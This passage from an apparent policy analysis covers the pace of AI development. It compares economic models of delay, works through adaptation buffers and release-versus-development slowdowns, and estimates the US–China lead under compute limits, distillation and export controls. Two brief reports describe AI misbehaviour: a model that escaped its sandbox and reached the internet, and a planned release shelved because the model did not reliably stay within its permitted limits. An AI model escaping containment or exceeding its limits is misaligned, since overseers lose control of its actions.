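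The race would also slow to the pace set by the common rule if every company published its capability findings immediately, because no company could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

Gan assumed that three racing companies put half their computing power into capability research and chose κ to produce that result, rather than deriving the speed of the race from data. The benefit of a common rule depends heavily on the danger at full speed. If that danger is 25 per cent instead of 75, the rule lowers it to about 4 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the danger is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ produces a race at the assumed speed. The three papers share most of their assumptions, so their agreement that early safety work is valuable counts as one piece of evidence.

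### The models side by side

| Model | What people learn during a delay | Can they undo harm? | Who decides | Recommended pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Whether the technology is harmful | In some sectors | A planner | Slow, then faster |
| Gans | Nothing without use | He studies both cases | A planner | Fast if they can, often partial if not |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Results of limited tests | By withdrawing a tested system | A regulator | Immediate release, or a test first |
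| Jones | Nothing | No | A planner | Depends on the value of extra consumption |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Nothing | No | Society as a whole | Faster if standing still is dangerous |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Part of the answer; use reveals more | No | A company under a regulator's cap | A limit that moves with the evidence |
| Gan on risk ceilings | How to make AI safer | No | A regulator | Safety first, then the original path a year late |
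| Gan on computing power | How to make AI safer | No | A regulator | Often full speed, with fewer services for customers |
| Gan on racing | How to make AI safer | No | Competing companies or a common rule | Far slower than a race |

Only the racing model varies the number of companies, and in it fewer companies are safer because they race less. The model leaves out the reasons for wanting more companies, such as having backups or limiting any one company's power. Gans also considers a more diverse set of AI designs. His *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* uses a separate model and finds that it can make sense to put more resources into a harmful line of research instead of spreading them across alternatives.

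None of these models measures resilience directly. Acemoglu and Lensman add up the damage sector by sector, so ten sectors failing together do ten times as much harm as one. If sectors rely on one another as backups, the real harm would be greater and the best pace of adoption would be slower.

Their η, the chance that a sector cannot switch back, is the closest any of the models comes to measuring resilience. A tax office can lower η by keeping its clerks in practice, and the adoption rule depends only on the product of μ, λ and η. In the invented example with 3 per cent growth, halving η would raise the share of sectors using the technology after fifteen years from 28 to 63 per cent. At year ten, halving η would reduce the risk of getting stuck by as much as nearly four more years without a disaster would.

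## Does slowing down spread capability or concentrate it?

A delay gives a tax office time to train its clerks. It can also concentrate capability or spread it, depending on whether companies slow release or development. If they develop models at full speed but release them later, the strongest systems stay inside a few firms in the meantime. If the leading companies develop more slowly, their rivals can catch up.

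Suppose a company is six months ahead of its closest rival, and both normally release each model as soon as they finish it. If the leader starts holding its models back for nine months, only its staff and chosen partners can use them during that time. But the public waits only six months for an equally good model, because the rival has released one by then. One company can't keep a capability scarce for longer than its lead. If the leader instead develops at half speed for a year, the rival catches up. The public then has the best models in existence, though they are six months less advanced than they would have been.

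When the rival catches up, the concentration index H falls, but response diversity may not rise much. Many followers train their models on the outputs of a more capable one, a method called distillation. A distilled model probably picks up some of the original's mistakes, so it may be a worse backup than its test scores suggest.

### What companies held back in 2026

Some of the delays in 2026 were to the release of models. From April, Anthropic gave only a limited group access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could do serious harm in cyberattacks. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, that danger led the White House to set up what amounts to compulsory approval of the most advanced models. In September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra but kept its strongest cyber features for a small group of testers. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had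 shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

Other delays slowed development. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training in September after a model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and reached the internet. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first stage of training, which builds a model's basic abilities and uses a great deal of computing power. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and said no safety incident had prompted the delay. On 30 November it also announced it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

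The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic had postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones. Postponing internal use limits access for the company's own staff as well as the public.

The 14-day wait has little effect on speed at present. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If AI multiplies the pace of research by m, a wait of w days costs at most

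w(1 − 1/m)

days of progress. With m at 2, the 14 days cost at most a week per model, and less in practice, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Even the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation would cost at most 30 to 45 days. But the wait matters more as AI does more of the research. If m rose to 10, the 14 days would cost up to 12.6.

Anthropic used some of the time it gained to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This also matters for concentration, because a company that holds back a powerful model has to keep it from being stolen. A thief who copied the weights could use the model right away and share it with others.

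The 18,000 figure is hard to judge without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain. If Anthropic found 99 per cent of them, about 180 are left, and if it found 90 per cent, about 2,000. The count is also Anthropic's own and concerns its own systems. The repairs help the public indirectly, by making theft less likely, but they do not prepare a hospital or a tax office for when others have an equally powerful model.

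### The time before everyone has it

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposed making the most of "adaptation buffers", the intervals between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. She considers this more realistic and less authoritarian than nonproliferation, because it involves accepting that the capability will spread and working out what people can do before it does.

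Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that people should use such an interval for societal adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion.

AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* suggests countering fraudulent emails with legal deterrence and insurance for victims, as well as the filters that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. The article also describes how societies adapted to cars. Road deaths rose for much of the twentieth century, then fell from around 1970 even as the number of cars grew. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving all helped. This is encouraging evidence that people can adapt to a dangerous technology without giving it up, but the adaptation took decades.

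The buffer before a new AI capability spreads lasts months. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the lag of open models, whose weights anyone can download, at about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. In September Mozilla estimated three to six months, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which reports that the lag could now grow to nine. These estimates differ partly because they compare different models on different tasks. An estimate that starts from a model's public release also leaves out any time its developer held it back.

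The buffer after Mythos has lasted longer than most of these figures. In June, Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai), promised an equally capable Chinese model by the end of the year. In December, eight months after the restricted release began, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* still described such a model as months away.

How much a buffer helps depends on how quickly defenders can act. The table assumes that they learn of a security flaw on the day the capability first appears, then repair half of the remaining vulnerable machines in each fixed interval.

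| Time needed to repair half the machines | Still vulnerable after 4 months | After 7 months | After 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25% | 9% | 1% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% | 22% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% | 47% |

A longer buffer helps slow organisations more than fast ones, because the fast ones have nearly finished their repairs by the seventh month. But speeding up repairs can improve safety more than lengthening the buffer. After seven months, an organisation that repairs half its unrepaired machines every two months is safer than one that repairs half every six months would be after thirteen months.

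A hospital outside the group with early access gets lasting protection only if someone in the group finds a flaw in software the hospital uses, the maker repairs it, and the hospital hears about the repair and installs it. If nobody in the group examines the hospital's old scanner software, the restricted release protects that software only by delaying attackers' access to the model for a few months. A full assessment of the Mythos and Astra restrictions would therefore count the repairs installed outside the group as well as the flaws the group finds.

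### Whether China would catch up

Amodei has said that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. The size of this lead and how it would change during a slowdown therefore limit how much time anyone can gain. In late 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published an analysis that tries to work this out.

The analysis starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, measured by release date. It suggests adding about two months to the American lead, because American companies often keep their strongest models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly.

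The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. On past trends, that would probably put China about 13 months behind if it had no American models to follow. The institute also estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of these months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI measured.

ChinaTalk estimates that following a leader is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one way to benefit. A laboratory a few months behind can also read about methods that have already worked, buy the same training data at a much lower price, or obtain secrets from spies. The analysis compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind another.

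A simple version of this reasoning shows why slower development and slower release have such different effects. It assumes that China reaches a given capability 6.5 months after American companies release it, or 13 months after they would have reached it at full speed, whichever comes first. The table shows the American lead inside the laboratories, in months. For comparison, the second column assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American models.

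| American delay | Slower development, China independent | Slower development, China follows | Slower release, China follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| 12 months | China leads by 5.5 | 1 | 13 |

If China depends on copying American models, American companies could develop several months more slowly and keep their lead, because the models that Chinese laboratories copy would also arrive later. This would work only until Chinese laboratories could reach the same point unaided. A two-year slowdown would leave China 11 months ahead even if it had depended on American models at the start. Amodei hoped for "a year or two", but on these figures the United States could slow down alone for only one year and keep its lead.

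Slower release widens American companies' true lead, because they keep developing new models while their followers have only older ones to study. With a 12-month delay, the American models available to the public would be only a month ahead of Chinese ones, while the companies' private models would be 13 months ahead. Slower release therefore protects the American lead by concentrating capability in American laboratories.

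ChinaTalk's own forecasts are more cautious than the table. It expects limits on development to shrink the American lead considerably but not eliminate it, and release delays to preserve or perhaps widen the true gap. American companies would lose revenue, but their customers would not necessarily move to Chinese suppliers.

### What limits on computing power would buy

One way to slow development is to limit the computing power that American companies use for training. ChinaTalk points out that each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the last, so companies could give up a large share of it and fall back less than one might expect. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, and every doubling counts equally, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Companies would then fall back 3.25 months if they gave up half their computing power, and 6.5 months if they gave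 up three-quarters.

But these months are also the only delay the limit produces, so a limit that takes away little of the lead also gains little time. After the initial setback, progress would continue at the old pace if computing power kept growing as before. To gain a whole year this way, companies would have to give up about 92 per cent of their computing power.

A limit on using AI for AI research would work differently, because its effect grows for as long as it lasts. If AI help doubles the pace of research, each year without it delays progress by six months. Such a limit could gain much more time, though regulators would find compliance harder to check than the number of chips in a data centre.

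The estimate of 13 months is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) estimated that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years, whereas the Institute for Progress's figures imply about 11 months. The Astral Codex Ten post argued that safety rules would have little effect on the race. This is plausible for testing requirements that add a few per cent to the cost of a model, but not for a slowdown long enough to retrain the staff of a tax office.

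It is also uncertain how much Chinese laboratories rely on American models. Moonshot, a Chinese company, says the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from design changes, not distillation. Another objection is that Chinese engineers use their chips more efficiently. ChinaTalk doubts this, because American laboratories can run more experiments and Chinese innovations also spread to them.

American companies have made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 to under 1 per cent. If these defences hold, delaying releases will add less to the American lead, because the defences and the delays both work by leaving followers less to copy.

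The defences are weakest in programming. A model that edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer necessarily exposes each action, and a follower can check the resulting code without knowing the reasoning behind it. Chinese laboratories seem to have relied on American models most heavily in programming. In a case that Anthropic disclosed in February, about 13 million of 16 million exchanges came from a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax that focused on programming agents. Programming is also the skill that matters most for AI that builds its successors.

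### A larger lead as the price of a pause

If a country can slow down only as much as its lead allows, it can make a longer slowdown possible by holding its rivals back. Amodei therefore wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Under this plan, developing AI more slowly and safely depends on one country's companies becoming more dominant.

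The United States has already tightened its controls through a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule restricts overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), guidance on 1 December gave some operators until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told VOA that barriers to distillation would affect Chinese laboratories sooner, because distilled data are useful for post-training, the later stage that improves a model at particular tasks. Limits on computing power would mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind each company's next major model.

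Zhipu expected to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but a person familiar with the matter told Reuters the new rules could push it into early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's work said the company's major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power.

For China as a whole, the effect may be smaller. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. At 3.25 months per doubling, losing remote access would set China back by about 1.3 months, and losing both would set it back by about 2.8. The same calculation implies that American limits on computing power would cause little delay, and that export controls would also cause little.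 But it may understate the effect of export controls because it treats all of China's chips as one pool, and a company that loses most of its own supply may be unable to train a large model at all.

The controls may also concentrate AI within China. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance seem to have large stocks of Nvidia chips, earn money from other businesses, and get priority access to the best chips made in China. Smaller companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu lose money and need to keep releasing models to attract funding. If some of them fail, the world will have fewer developers and probably fewer open models.

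This would lengthen the adaptation buffer, because attackers would wait longer for a powerful model they could download. It would also remove possible backups. A tax office that keeps an open model on its own computers in case its American supplier fails could keep using it but might not get a better one. The office would lose less if the open model was distilled from the supplier's, since the two might have failed together anyway.

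### What second place costs

Opponents of a slowdown don't accept that the American lead is safe. President Trump says that slowing down would let China catch up quickly and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. His former AI adviser David Sacks put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". On this view, even the best column in the table is too risky, because its estimates could be wrong by several months.

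Chinese commentators, who see the proposal as an attempt to hold China back, also doubt that anyone will follow it. An expert quoted in Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* predicted in September that no company would really slow down. Anthropic has since postponed its pretraining by six weeks, which is weak evidence against the prediction. The newspaper also cites Stanford University's finding that the best American models led the best Chinese ones by only 2.7 per cent. That is consistent with a lag of several months, because a model may improve by only a few per cent on a test in that time.

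In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that the race continues after somebody has built very advanced AI. The winner receives the benefits year by year, minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson expects accidents to be frequent, because companies are adding unpredictable software to systems that are already complex and tightly linked. In a survey he cites, almost a quarter of companies using AI made at least moderate use of AI agents, but only one in five had a mature way of governing them.

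On this view, resilience is a competitive advantage, and a country that arrives second can still come out ahead. Let the first country gain a net benefit of a each year, and let the second start ℓ years later but gain b a year, because it loses less to accidents. The second country's total overtakes the first's after

ℓb/(b − a)

years. If the second starts a year late and gains 80 a year against the first country's 60, it overtakes after four years. If it gains only 66, it needs 11. Jackson argues that even modest advantages in resilience could be enough, which is true in this example only if the contest lasts more than a decade and the first country doesn't learn to manage its accidents in the meantime.

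Jackson's argument applies to futures between abundance and catastrophe. It doesn't address the fear that a lead of a few months would let one country disable its rivals, leaving them no later years in which to catch up. It also doesn't require slower development. Jackson puts more weight on how people deploy AI and prepare for its failures, and a country could do both at full speed if its institutions kept up.

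Even people who favour a slowdown have not settled how large a lead it would require. Zilan Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that several people in Washington told her the United States needed to be further ahead before it could slow down, but none could say how far. She thinks the obstacle is largely fear, which a larger lead may not relieve.

A government could test this by deciding in advance the minimum lead it wants to keep. If it wanted to stay at least three months ahead of China, then by the figures above it could slow development by 3.5 months if China needed no American models, and by 10 months if China depended on them.
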